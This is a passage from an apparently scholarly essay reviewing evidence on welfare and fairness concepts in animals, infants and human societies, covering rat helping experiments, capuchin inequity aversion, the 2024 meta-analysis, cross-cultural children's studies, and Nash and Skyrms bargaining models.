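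These two theories differ over a man John Rawls imagined, whose one wish is to count blades of grass and who enjoys doing it. He gets pleasure and what he wants, but his life contains little else that most objective lists include.

So people could mean at least three different variables by "well off". These usually rise and fall together, so it is easy to learn one and mistake it for another. The natural latent conditions show how this could happen. The businessman's face at breakfast and his conversation at dinner both reveal that he is contented, but neither reveals that his wife is deceiving him. A mind that observed only people's moods could form an excellent concept of contentment but no concept of welfare as the other two theories understand it. To form one, it would need to see things like the company accounts and know why they mattered to him.

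### Good and bad states in other animals

All three theories give some weight to valence, the positive or negative character of a state for the creature in it. Evidence of valence is therefore evidence that an animal can be well or badly off.

Trade-offs are better evidence of feeling than merely approaching good things and avoiding bad ones, since bacteria swim towards sugar and few people think it feels good to them. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported in 2009 that hermit crabs given small electric shocks inside their shells were more likely to leave the kinds of shell they liked less. A simple reflex would have driven them out of either kind equally often. In 2022, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues found that bumblebees avoided hot feeders when every feeder held equally sweet sugar water, but avoided them less when the cooler feeders held a weaker solution. Both results suggest that the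 animal weighs a harm against a benefit on something like a common scale.

Researchers have also borrowed from the study of human moods the idea that anxious or depressed people tend to expect the worst when a situation is ambiguous. In the original judgement-bias test, from 2004, rats learned to respond one way to a tone that signalled food and another way to a tone that signalled unpleasant noise. The experimenters then played a tone of intermediate pitch. A rat counted as optimistic if it responded as if food were coming, and pessimistic if it responded as if noise were coming. These terms describe the rats' responses and don't imply that rats experience optimism as people do.

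*Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues, 2020) combined 459 results from 71 studies of 22 species. Animals in better conditions made more optimistic choices than animals in worse ones. The difference was small overall but larger when the analysis excluded the two signals whose meaning the animals already knew, as expected if mood matters most when a signal's meaning is unclear.

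This result is partly circular. Nobody can measure an animal's feelings directly, so Lagisz and colleagues had to judge which conditions were better in some other way. If the original researchers had stated which effect they expected, Lagisz and colleagues relied on that. Otherwise they considered, for example, whether the animals would work to get a treatment or to escape it. The result therefore shows that animals choose more pessimistically in conditions that people have other reasons to think are bad for them.

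Drugs allow a more independent check, because people can say how a drug makes them feel. *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias* (Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2020) combined 20 studies in which researchers gave animals drugs known to affect human moods. Overall, the drugs changed the animals' choices in the predicted direction. But drugs that cause anxiety or low mood had larger effects than drugs that relieve them, and antidepressants that act on the adrenergic system, which is involved in the early response to stress, made animals more pessimistic.

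The test is a weak guide to mood even in people, who can report how they feel; *The Effects of Negative Affect and Dispositional Pessimism on Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* found only small effects. If the link between mood and judgement is that weak in humans, a single animal's choices reveal little about its mood. The animal's choices may also have a cause other than mood. Animals usually respond less as a signal moves away from the rewarded one, and *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* proposes that an experience such as stress could shift the curve that describes this decline.

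Similar results in insects matter most for convergence. In *Physically stressed bees expect less reward in an active choice judgement bias test*, stressed bees responded to ambiguous signals as if they expected a smaller reward. Together with the hot-feeder results, this is reasonable evidence that bees have states that work like good and bad moods, although whether bees feel anything remains open. It is less clear that such states evolved more than once. Neville and colleagues note that the receptors for the brain chemicals involved are very similar across species, which suggests that at least some of the mechanism was inherited from a common ancestor.

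Whichever history is right, these experiments concern the animal's own state. A stressed bee may be badly off without understanding that another bee could be badly off too.

### Rats that open doors

To represent another animal's welfare, a creature must register how the other is doing. The best-known evidence that rodents do this comes from an experiment with trapped rats. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena with its cagemate shut inside a narrow plastic tube. Only the free rat could open the door, and nobody had trained it to. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the tube, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions such as an empty tube or a toy rat. When a second tube held chocolate, the free rats opened both and usually left some chocolate for the cagemate.

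A rat that frees a trapped cagemate may be concerned for it, or may simply want company, as Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first taught rats to open the door, so that learning could not explain how quickly they did it. The rats opened the door more often and sooner when a cagemate was behind it than when the space was empty. This shows that the cagemate matters to the rat, but a rat that wanted company would behave the same way.

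Several experiments have tried to separate the two motives. The review *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* describes one in which a rat could pull a chain to let another rat out of a pool of water. Helpers pulled the chain even though the soaked rat escaped into a separate chamber where they couldn't reach it. In another experiment, rats opened a door for a rat in a pool of water but not for one in a dry pool, even though the dry rat would have provided the same company.

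*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports a similar result. Rats given midazolam, which reduces anxiety, did not free a trapped cagemate. They still opened a tube to get chocolate, so they were able and motivated to open doors. If rats free cagemates only for company, the treated rats should have done so too, unless the drug also made company less attractive.

These results count against the desire for company, but they fit another explanation, emotional contagion, in which one animal's state spreads to another, as when one baby's crying makes others in a nursery cry. A free rat that hears distress calls may become distressed itself and open the door because that makes the calls stop. It would be relieving its own discomfort without needing to represent how the other rat was doing. Contagion predicts the drug result, since a rat that can't become anxious has no discomfort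 to relieve. It also predicts that a dry rat will get no help, since it isn't distressed.

The same doubt arose about some of the earliest work. *Why help others?*, a review of research on rodents and young children, describes experiments from the 1960s in which rats pressed a bar to help a rat that was hanging in a harness or receiving shocks. In 1963 J. J. Lavery and P. J. Foley reported that rats would also press a bar to turn off plain noise, which suggests that the helpers may have been trying to stop the noise the other rat was making.

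Habit and curiosity play a part too. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* describes a study in which rats that had freed their cagemates many times went on opening the tubes just as often and as fast when the tubes were empty. Mice also open tubes that hold other mice. *Helping-Like Behaviour in Mice Towards Conspecifics Constrained Inside Tubes* concluded that the mice could tell what was in the tube but that their motive was unknown. A follow-up that included a tube with a ball in it, *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint Tool* (Ueno, Suemitsu and colleagues, 2019), attributed the behaviour to an interest in the tube itself. But curiosity is a poor explanation for rats, because they free familiar companions more readily than strangers, as the review *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* points out.

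### Avoiding harm, consoling and reviving

A rat can also protect another by avoiding an action that harms it. In 2020 Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues let rats choose between two levers that gave the same amount of food. Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, the experimenters made that lever also shock a rat next door. On average the rats then used it less, though they varied widely, and it made no difference whether they knew the neighbour. They still avoided the harmful lever when it gave twice as much food as the other, but not when it gave three times as much. When the experimenters temporarily shut down the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the frontal brain, the rats avoided the harmful lever less.

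Rats that had been shocked themselves avoided the harmful lever more. A person who has had kidney stones may likewise be more sympathetic to someone who has them now. But contagion could also produce the result in rats, since a neighbour's squeals would upset a rat more if it had learned to connect them with pain.

Consolation is harder to explain by contagion alone. In 2016 James Burkett and colleagues separated pairs of prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting bonds, and gave one of each pair mild shocks out of the other's sight. When the two were reunited, the unharmed vole groomed its partner much more than it did after a separation without shocks. It did this for mates and siblings but not for strangers. Meadow voles, a related species that doesn't form such bonds, showed no such increase.

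The unharmed prairie voles also showed a matching rise in stress hormone, so they probably had caught their partner's stress. But contagion alone wouldn't necessarily make them approach and groom their partner, which tends to calm a vole, because a distressed animal could just as well run away from the source of its distress. Natural selection could still have given prairie voles a rule such as "groom a familiar vole that smells of stress", which would produce the same behaviour without any idea of how the partner feels.

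Wenjian Sun and colleagues (2025) found that mice sniffed and groomed an anaesthetised cagemate, then bit at the mouth and often pulled its tongue out of its mouth. When the experimenters put a plastic ball in the unconscious mouse's mouth, its companion removed the ball about 80% of the time. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, traced a connection from the tongue to the brain through which this treatment helps the unconscious mouse wake.

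An anaesthetised mouse doesn't squeal or struggle, so its companion can't be catching distress from it in the usual way. But Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, warned against concluding that the mice intend to revive each other. The behaviour is useful, but a mouse could perform it just because a limp, unresponsive companion is strange. The case is also an odd one for a concept of welfare, because an anaesthetised mouse isn't suffering, so hedonism implies that nothing is going badly for it at that moment. Its companion may be representing the lack of movement, if it represents anything.

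A sharper experiment would let an animal learn about another's needs and then remove the visible signs of them. Ljerka Ostojić and colleagues came close to this in 2013 with Eurasian jays, whose males feed their mates. A female ate one kind of larva until she had had enough, and the male then chose which of two kinds to give her. Males that had watched her eat tended to give her the other kind. Males that had not watched her did not, so her behaviour during feeding was evidently not enough to guide them. This comes nearer to representing what another individual wants than anything in the work on trapped rats, although a male could have followed a simpler rule about varying the food. The experiment also concerns only one desire, and a male that feeds his mate well may be serving his own interest in having chicks.

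### Helpers and hinderers

Researchers have also asked whether onlookers judge those who help or obstruct someone else. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either character, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. Infants had no such preference when the object on the hill was inanimate. Many people took this as evidence that babies have a sense of good and bad conduct before they can speak.

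A much larger study, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, did not find the preference. Thirty-seven laboratories in the ManyBabies collaboration tested 1,018 infants between about five and ten months old, 567 of whom gave usable results. About 49% of those who saw the climber chose the helper, as would be expected if they chose at random. The effect may be weaker than the original study suggested, appear at a later age or not exist. The result also doesn't show whether infants can tell helpers from hinderers, because they could notice the difference without preferring either.

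Adult bonobos seem to distinguish helping from hindering, but they prefer the hinderer. Krupenye and Hare (2018), in *Bonobos Prefer Individuals that Hinder Others over Those that Help*, showed 24 bonobos an animated version of the hill scene and let them choose between paper cut-outs of the two characters, each lying on a piece of apple. The bonobos chose the hinderer in 62.5% of trials. Eleven chose it most of the time, and two favoured the helper. When the characters moved a lifeless ball up or down the hill instead, the bonobos showed no significant preference.

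Bonobos showed the same pattern when the actors were people. They watched one person drop a toy out of reach, a second try to hand it back and a third snatch it. Among 22 bonobos the preference for the snatcher was too weak to be significant, but the 14 adults chose the snatcher 61% of the time. In another experiment, Krupenye and Hare first checked which of two people each bonobo already liked and gave that person the role of helper. After the toy scene, 10 of 18 adults shifted towards the snatcher and only 3 towards the helper.

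The bonobos may have understood that one character blocked the other's goal and liked it more for that. If so, they represented the blocked goal without caring about it in the way humans do. But they may have tracked only which character won. In the last experiment, one animated shape repeatedly pushed another out of a place that both wanted, and the bonobos preferred the shape that won. A bonobo looking for powerful allies could pick the winner without representing how the loser is doing.

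Krupenye and Hare suggested that the preference for helpers evolved in humans after our ancestors separated from those of other apes. This proposal relied on the infant findings, so the ManyBabies result weakens it. Bonobos under nine years old showed no reliable preference either, so the young of both species may start without one. Human adults generally prefer helpers, but if babies don't, people may acquire much of that preference as they grow up.

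The helpers and hinderers affected whether another character got what it wanted, and the climber never gave anything like a cry of pain. These experiments therefore bear on desire satisfaction, which is what matters in desire theories of welfare, while the experiments with distressed rats bear on pleasure and pain, which are what matter in hedonism. Even if both lines of research succeeded completely, they would not show that babies, bonobos and rats represent the same thing.

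### Words for good and bad feelings

Humans have concepts of how others feel, and we can compare these concepts across languages. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, studied 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages from 20 language families. They looked for cases where a language uses one word for two concepts, which often happens when speakers regard the two as similar. For example, Persian has a word that covers both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one that covers grief and anxiety. They used many such cases to work out which emotions each language family groups together.

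The groupings differed a great deal. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of language families averaged 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colours. One family groups anger with envy, while another groups it with hatred and pride. Families closer together geographically tended to have more similar groupings, which suggests that people inherit these concepts from their ancestors or borrow them from their neighbours.

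But the groupings rarely mixed words for pleasant and unpleasant feelings, though some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love. Jackson and colleagues tested six features that might explain the groupings, including how certain or how sociable an emotion is. Valence was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 language families they could analyse, and activation, meaning how aroused the body is, was the best in the other six.

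This is better evidence about value-laden concepts than the studies of everyday words for plants and games, because emotion words are closely tied to what matters to people. It suggests that a very different human culture would still separate good feelings from bad ones but might not have our concept of anger. An alien or an AI system that wanted to describe human feelings briefly would also do well to start with valence. But all the speakers had human bodies, and Jackson and colleagues connect valence with the processes that keep the body in balance. The study therefore can't show that a mind without such a body would find the distinction useful for any purpose beyond predicting creatures that have one.

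### From a bad moment to a life going badly

Valence may well be the best-supported ingredient of any of the four value-laden concepts. There is behavioural evidence for it in mammals, birds, crabs and insects, and it helps organise emotion words in a wide range of language families. But this evidence mostly shows that creatures have good and bad states, or that humans talk about them. The evidence that other animals represent such states in each other is much weaker, judged by the tests that the evidence for number nearly passed.

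Most of the evidence on how animals respond to another's distress comes from rodents, which are all fairly close relatives, and researchers still dispute the controls for simpler cues. Nobody has identified a signature limit that different species share in these responses. The neural evidence is ambiguous. In 2019 Maria Carrillo and colleagues found cells in the anterior cingulate cortex of rats that responded both when a rat was in pain and when it saw another rat in pain. One would expect this if rats use their own pain to represent another's, but also if distress merely spreads by contagion. The fact that two rats are both distressed doesn't show that either has a concept of distress. Similarly, a person who catches a friend's panic in a crowd may not know that the friend is frightened.

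The human concept of welfare also covers more than the present moment. A parent who holds a crying child still for a vaccination makes the child feel worse now so that the child will be better off later. To understand this, someone has to represent how the child's life will go and compare that with how the child feels now. A rat that responded only to distress would try to stop the injection. None of the experiments on rats, voles or mice tested whether an animal would let a companion suffer briefly for the companion's own good, a case where welfare differs from momentary valence.

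## Fairness in animals, infants and human societies

Welfare is about how one individual is doing, but fairness usually involves comparing individuals. A worker who is content with her wages may feel wronged when she learns that a colleague earns twice as much for the same job, even though her own life has not changed. A mind could therefore have a good concept of welfare without having any concept of fairness.

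People also disagree about what fairness requires. Suppose Maya and Tom earn £120 for clearing a garden. Maya did two thirds of the work, and Tom needs £100 by tonight or he will lose his room. If fairness means equality, each should get £60. If it means reward for merit, Maya should get £80 and Tom £40. If it means meeting the most urgent need, Tom should get £100 and Maya £20. If they freely agreed beforehand to toss a coin for the whole sum, the winner can keep all £120 because the procedure was fair.

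Most experiments on animals and infants test only for equality. An animal that objected to every unequal split would share part of the human concept of fairness, but it would also object to paying someone more for doing more work.

### Cucumber and grapes

The experiment that began this field used brown capuchin monkeys with at least two years' experience trading tokens for food. In *Monkeys reject unequal pay*, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal (2003) put two monkeys in adjoining compartments separated by mesh. The experimenter gave each monkey in turn a small granite rock, which it had 60 seconds to hand back in exchange for food. In the equality test, both monkeys received a piece of cucumber. In the inequality test, the partner received a grape, which all the monkeys preferred, while the subject still received cucumber.

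The experiment had two further conditions. In one, the partner got the grape without trading for it. In the other, the subject had no partner, and the experimenter put the grape in the empty compartment.

Only females had reacted to inequality in preliminary tests, so the full comparison covers five monkeys. In the equality test, they failed to complete an exchange less than 5% of the time. They failed much more often in the other three conditions, and most often when the partner got a grape without exchanging anything. In slightly over half of the failures, the monkey returned the rock but refused the cucumber. Some monkeys threw the cucumber out of the chamber.

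However, the monkeys also refused more often when the grape went to an empty compartment, even though nobody was being treated unfairly. Brosnan and de Waal pointed out that these refusals became rarer during the test, whereas refusals became more common when a partner was eating the grapes. But with five monkeys, the statistical test they used for this comparison could not give a p-value below 0.06.

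The monkeys may also have been reacting to the sight of grapes. According to the original report, grapes were visible in every condition except the equality test. But *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* (Oberliessen and Kalenscher, 2019) reports that a later paper from the same laboratory said they were equally visible in that test.

### Which species object, and to what

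Inequity aversion is a negative response to an unequal division. It is called disadvantageous when the individual objecting gets less and advantageous when that individual gets more. After 2003, researchers reported the disadvantageous kind in chimpanzees, macaques, marmosets, crows, dogs and other animals. Other researchers found no sign of it in orangutans, gorillas and several parrots, or in some other groups of capuchins and chimpanzees.

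Brosnan suggested that the response evolved along with cooperation between unrelated animals. An animal that notices its partner taking more than half of a shared catch can look for a better partner. This would explain the results in orangutans and squirrel monkeys, which cooperate relatively little. It also fits the finding in *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion* (Heaney, Gray and Taylor, 2017), since kea are parrots that live in groups but do not appear to cooperate in the wild. It doesn't explain why some experiments found no such response in capuchins, chimpanzees and cleaner fish, all of which cooperate.

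Disappointment is a simpler explanation. Seeing better food may make an animal like its own food less, even if no other animal gets the better food. In 2006 Peter Roma and colleagues found that capuchins refused cucumber about equally often whether their partner received grapes or cucumber, but refused it more often if they had been getting grapes themselves. However, the monkeys in this study did not have to work for their food, and other experiments suggest that animals object to inequality mainly when they do.

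Jan Engelmann and colleagues proposed in 2017 that chimpanzees are disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given them something better. In their experiment, either a person or a machine supplied the food, and the subject either had a partner or was alone. The chimpanzees refused food more often when a person supplied it, but having a partner made no difference.

Oberliessen and Kalenscher object that this explanation also assumes the chimpanzee understands a lot, because it has to realise that the person could have behaved differently. They add that such a chimpanzee might still feel unfairly treated and blame the person rather than its partner. This is a reasonable point about feelings, but the chimpanzee could feel this way without comparing two shares, just as a child can resent a parent for withholding a biscuit when there is no other child in the house.

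### The 2024 meta-analysis

Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, collected the original data from 23 studies in which animals could accept or refuse what they were offered. The data covered 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. They first tested whether animals refused more often when a partner got better food, or the same food for less effort. They then tested whether animals refused more often when better food was visible, regardless of who received it. Finally, they used only the conditions with better food visible to test whether a partner's better treatment affected refusals.

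The table shows their estimates converted to odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a refusal doubled. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | All species | Chimpanzees | Capuchins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, against all other conditions | 1.29 (0.97 to 1.72) | 0.93 (0.53 to 1.67) | 1.45 (0.75 to 2.66) |
| Better food on show, against no better food on show | 1.67 (1.11 to 2.60) | 1.73 (0.96 to 3.40) | 2.66 (0.74 to 10.2) |
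| Partner treated better, against better food merely on show | 1.00 (0.68 to 1.41) | 0.92 (0.51 to 1.89) | 1.39 (0.86 to 2.29) |

Across all species, animals clearly refused more often when they could see better food. Whether a partner received that food made no measurable difference. The original capuchin experiment can't separate the two possible causes well, because refusals also rose when no monkey received the grape.

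The intervals are wide enough, though, that unfair treatment could still raise the odds of a refusal by about 40% across all species, or more than double them in capuchins. Averaging over 18 species could also hide an effect in one of them. Ritov and colleagues partly addressed this by separately analysing the species that earlier studies had reported as inequity averse, and again found no effect. They could not get the data from seven eligible studies, but only one of those had reported inequity aversion. The analysis does not cover the experiments on dogs, which mostly counted how many commands a dog obeyed before it gave up.

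Humans behave differently on similar tasks. Ritov and colleagues cite studies of adults and children that used equivalent procedures and found that social comparison had an effect beyond disappointment. Even human refusals are only partly social, however. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which adults rejected unequal offers more often from a person than from a computer. They still rejected many of the computer's offers, even though nobody else stood to gain from them.

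### What a refusal can reveal

A monkey that throws away its cucumber ends up with nothing while its partner still has a grape, so refusing makes the division even less equal. McGetrick and Range (2018), in *Inequity aversion in dogs*, contrast this with the ultimatum game, the usual test for humans. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A person who dislikes inequality can therefore remove it by refusing.

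An animal that refuses also loses food, so a hungry one may accept a division it dislikes. Schweinfurth and Call (2021) found that capuchins were more likely to show inequity aversion if they had access to food before or after the test, or if they had to work for their reward, especially by pulling. Ritov and colleagues reply that hunger should also hide disappointment, which they did find. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* points out that experiments repeatedly find that capuchins return favours when sharing food, whereas results on inequity vary with seemingly minor details of the experiment or the housing.

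A better test would let an animal choose between an equal and an unequal division when its own share is the same in both. *Inequity aversion in social species* (Oberließen, 2019) describes such a test for rats. A rat entered one of two compartments, and its partner then entered the compartment opposite. One choice gave each rat one pellet, and the other gave the chooser one and its partner three. In a control condition, a toy rat took the partner's place.

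The experimenters sorted the 19 rats that made the choices into inequity-averse and neutral groups according to their sensitivity to unequal rewards. The averse rats preferred the equal side with a real partner but not with a toy one. This rules out simple explanations such as a response to the sound of falling pellets. But the experimenters put rats in the averse group because of how they responded to inequality, so the difference in that group is less impressive than it looks.

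Dominant rats showed the stronger preference for equal shares, which suggests a motive other than fairness. A rat that usually eats first may dislike seeing another rat get more. Choosing equal shares leaves its own food unchanged but gives its partner two fewer pellets, so jealousy could explain the choice as well as fairness could.

In other experiments, rats preferred a side where they and a partner both got food to a side where only they did. Jealousy alone would not produce that preference, so the two results together are better evidence of a liking for equality than either is alone. However, Oberliessen and Kalenscher said it was unclear whether a single mental process underlies both. Wolves and dogs showed no preference for equality in a similar choice task on a touchscreen, though they may just have kept choosing the option they had come to prefer in training.

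*Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the meta-analysis so far. In the first study, the researchers repeated a 2009 token-exchange experiment, keeping both kinds of food visible throughout, and combined the old and new results. The odds that a bonobo completed an exchange were 3.25 times higher when its partner got the same food than when its partner got something better. The 2009 report found no inequity aversion, but it analysed bonobos together with chimpanzees and orangutans.

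Radovanović and colleagues' second study repeated Engelmann's test with either a person or a machine handing out the food. If the bonobos disliked inequality, they should have refused more food whenever a partner was present. They did so with the machine, and disappointment in a human can't explain that. They did not do so with a person, even though a person had also handed out the food in the first study, and the researchers had no plausible explanation for this. Only six bonobos took part, three of them with the machine. The results are a good reason to test more bonobos, but three animals are too few to outweigh a null result from hundreds.

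Animals also seem to care little when they get more than their partners. *How primates (including us!) respond to inequity* reports that neither chimpanzees nor capuchins changed their behaviour when they were favoured. A later review, *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice* (Brosnan, 2023), mentions limited evidence that apes sometimes respond to being favoured. An animal that objects only when it gets less may care about its own share rather than about how rewards are divided.

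### Infants and children

Human infants notice unequal divisions that don't affect them. Marco Schmidt and Jessica Sommerville reported in 2011 that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person gave one of two people more food than the other, which suggests that they expected equal shares. In 2012 Stephanie Sloane, Renée Baillargeon and David Premack found a similar expectation in 19-month-olds who watched someone give toys to two giraffe puppets. The infants showed no such expectation when the giraffes were lifeless, so they weren't just responding to how uneven the two sides looked.

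Sloane and colleagues also tested whether infants take work into account. Infants aged 21 months expected two people to each get a reward if both had tidied up, but not if one had played while the other did all the work. If this result holds up, toddlers have some idea of merit as well as equality.

But looking longer is a sign of surprise, not disapproval. By this age most infants have seen many adults share out food, and they may simply have learned what usually happens. The studies were also small, as was the helper and hinderer experiment that ManyBabies failed to confirm.

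Older children will give up sweets to avoid an unequal division. *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), by Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues, reports tests of 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept a division of sweets or reject it, which left both children with none. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies were rejecting divisions that gave them less than the other child. Children began to reject divisions that gave them more only in Canada, Uganda and the United States, and at a later age.

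The difference matters because a child who turns down one sweet when the other child would get four may want equality, or may want to stop the other child from getting ahead. McGetrick and Range cite evidence that such spite does drive these rejections. A child who gives up four sweets because the other child would get only one can't be acting from that motive. Aversion to getting less is therefore weaker evidence of a concern for equality, even though it is more widespread. The better evidence is aversion to getting more, which comes from three societies.

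Children may learn part of this from those around them. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* reports that people can acquire an aversion to getting less than others, or to getting more, by learning what others prefer. In 2015 Marie Schäfer, Daniel Haun and Michael Tomasello compared how children in three societies divided what they had earned together. German children divided it almost exactly in proportion to what each had contributed. Children from an egalitarian, partly hunter-gatherer society in Namibia divided it more equally and considered merit only to a limited extent. Children from a Kenyan herding society, where elders have authority, did not take merit into account. Children from the three societies might therefore have had different views about Maya and Tom.

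Adults' ideas of fairness also vary between societies. In a study published in 2001, Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, the average offer was about 26% of the money, and people almost never refused. Among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, the average was more than half. Some Au and Gnau players in Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it. People in these societies may all care about how others treat them, but they don't agree on what counts as a fair offer.

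### The word "fair"

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argued in *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006) that "fair" has no exact equivalent in most other languages, including other European ones. German speakers, for example, borrowed the word from English. She connected it with an ideal in English-speaking societies, in which free individuals pursue their own aims but accept limits on how they may treat one another. If she is right, researchers who say that children in Senegal or Peru have a sense of fairness may be imposing an English category on them.

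The usual objection is that people can have a concept without having a word for it. Someone can enjoy a rival's failure without ever having heard the word "Schadenfreude". German's borrowing of the English word "fair" supports both sides. German speakers evidently lacked a word with quite the same meaning, but they learned "fair" and found it useful, which would be surprising if the idea were foreign to them. They also already had *gerecht*, which shares much of its meaning.

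Wierzbicka compares meanings in such detail that few words in any two languages match exactly. The lack of an exact match for "fair" is therefore weak evidence that speakers of another language don't recognise unfair divisions, and better evidence that they group them with different things. In English, a division of sweets, a referee, a price and a fight can all be fair, but another language may not use one word for all four. Since "fair" is a thick concept, speakers who disagree about what people owe each other might also draw its boundaries differently.

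### Why bargainers might settle on half

The best case for convergence on fairness is that any creatures that have to divide things with each other face the same mathematical problem, and its solution may be the same for all of them. This argument doesn't depend on evidence about animals or words.

Suppose two people can share a cake if they agree on a division and otherwise get nothing, and each values cake in proportion to the amount. In 1950 John Nash set out conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, and two of them are enough for this case. No cake should go to waste, so if one person gets a share x, the other gets 1 − x. And if the two people are in exactly the same position, the agreement should treat them the same, so x = 1 − x, which gives x = ½.

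Nash needed two further conditions for cases where the people's positions differ. The result should not depend on the units in which anyone measures benefits, or on alternatives that the parties would not have chosen anyway. He proved that the only rule meeting all four conditions is to maximise the product of the two people's gains. If they would get d₁ and d₂ without an agreement, the rule maximises:

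(x − d₁)(1 − x − d₂)

The solution is x = (1 + d₁ − d₂) / 2, which is again one half if d₁ and d₂ are equal.

This argument isn't specific to humans, but it relies on Nash's assumption that the agreement should treat people in the same position alike, which is already close to an idea of fairness. Self-interest alone doesn't lead to equal treatment. If Tom is certain to insist on 70% of the cake, Maya's best response is to ask for 30%, and neither can then gain by changing their demand. The same is true of every other way of dividing the whole cake.

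### Populations that learn to demand half

The philosopher Brian Skyrms tried to explain the equal split without assuming it. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), he described populations whose members repeatedly meet in pairs to divide a cake. Each member demands a fixed share, and if a pair's demands add up to more than the whole cake, neither gets anything. Strategies that earn more become more common, because their users have more offspring or because others copy them.

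In a simple version, the possible demands are a third, a half and two thirds. If everyone demands half, the population is stable, because anyone who asks for more gets nothing and anyone who asks for less gets less. But a population is also stable if half its members demand a third and the other half demand two thirds. The modest members always get a third. The greedy ones get two thirds when they meet a modest one and otherwise nothing, so they average a third too. Newcomers who make the fair demand of half succeed only against the modest members, so they average ½ × ½, or a quarter, and die out.

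Which outcome a population reaches depends on where it starts. The starting points that lead to an outcome form its basin of attraction. In 1999 Jason Alexander and Skyrms simulated 100,000 random starting populations dividing a cake of ten slices. About 62% ended with everyone demanding half, and about 27% ended with some members demanding four slices and the rest demanding six.

Fair demands do better if similar individuals tend to meet. Suppose that individuals meet their own kind in a fraction e of meetings and meet at random in the rest. In the three-demand version, the unequal population settles where greedy members meet modest ones exactly half the time, and everyone still averages a third. Fair newcomers also meet modest members half the time, and they meet one another in a fraction e of meetings, so their average is ¼ + e/2. If e is greater than one sixth, this is more than a third,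 and fair newcomers can take over the unequal population.

Neighbourhoods have a similar effect. When Alexander and Skyrms had each individual bargain only with its neighbours and copy the most successful of them, more than 99% of populations came to divide the cake equally. However, Justin D'Arms, Robert Batterman and Krzysztof Górny had objected in 1998 that individuals might also meet their own kind less often than they would by chance. Greedy individuals benefit from avoiding each other and seeking modest partners, which would help the unequal population to survive.

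### Morality as cooperation

Evidence from human societies supports the broader idea that moral rules solve problems of cooperation. For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. These included helping relatives, returning favours, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of others.

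This agreement is impressive, but it is not about equal shares. If two hunters both claim a carcass, they can cut it in half, leave it to whoever found it or give it to the senior hunter. All three methods avoid a fight and count as cooperation on Curry's list. A theory that explains why people approve of all three doesn't explain why anyone would call the equal split fair and the senior hunter's claim unfair. The records also come only from humans, who share a long evolutionary history.

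### From a fair demand to a concept of fairness

The members of Skyrms's populations don't need any concepts. A number determines how much each one demands, and bacteria competing for sugar could fit the same model. The simulations show how fair behaviour can spread, but a creature could reliably take half without representing what anyone else is due. With a concept of fairness, it could also judge whether two strangers had divided something fairly, or recognise that Tom was cheated if Maya used a weighted coin.

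The behaviour could plausibly give rise to at least part of the concept. A creature that bargains with many partners has to predict which offers they will accept, and if most of them demand half, it benefits from representing equal shares. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people who can't communicate often coordinate on whatever option stands out, and an equal split stands out to anyone who can compare quantities. The evidence on number suggests that many animals can do this, at least approximately. So a concept of equal shares between partners in the same position is a reasonable candidate for convergence.

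The argument is weaker for cases like Maya and Tom's, where more than one division stands out. An equal split would give each of them £60, but giving two thirds of the money to the person who did two thirds of the work is just as easy to identify. Bargaining theory doesn't determine which of these is fair, and the children in Germany, Namibia and Kenya gave different answers to a similar question.

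Inequality can arise even between groups that start out equal. In 2001 Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young simulated bargainers who learned from experience and carried one of two arbitrary labels. Sometimes bargainers learned to share equally with others of their own label, while one group regularly took the larger share when dealing with the other. Once bargainers expected one group to demand more than the other, each individual did best by acting on that expectation.

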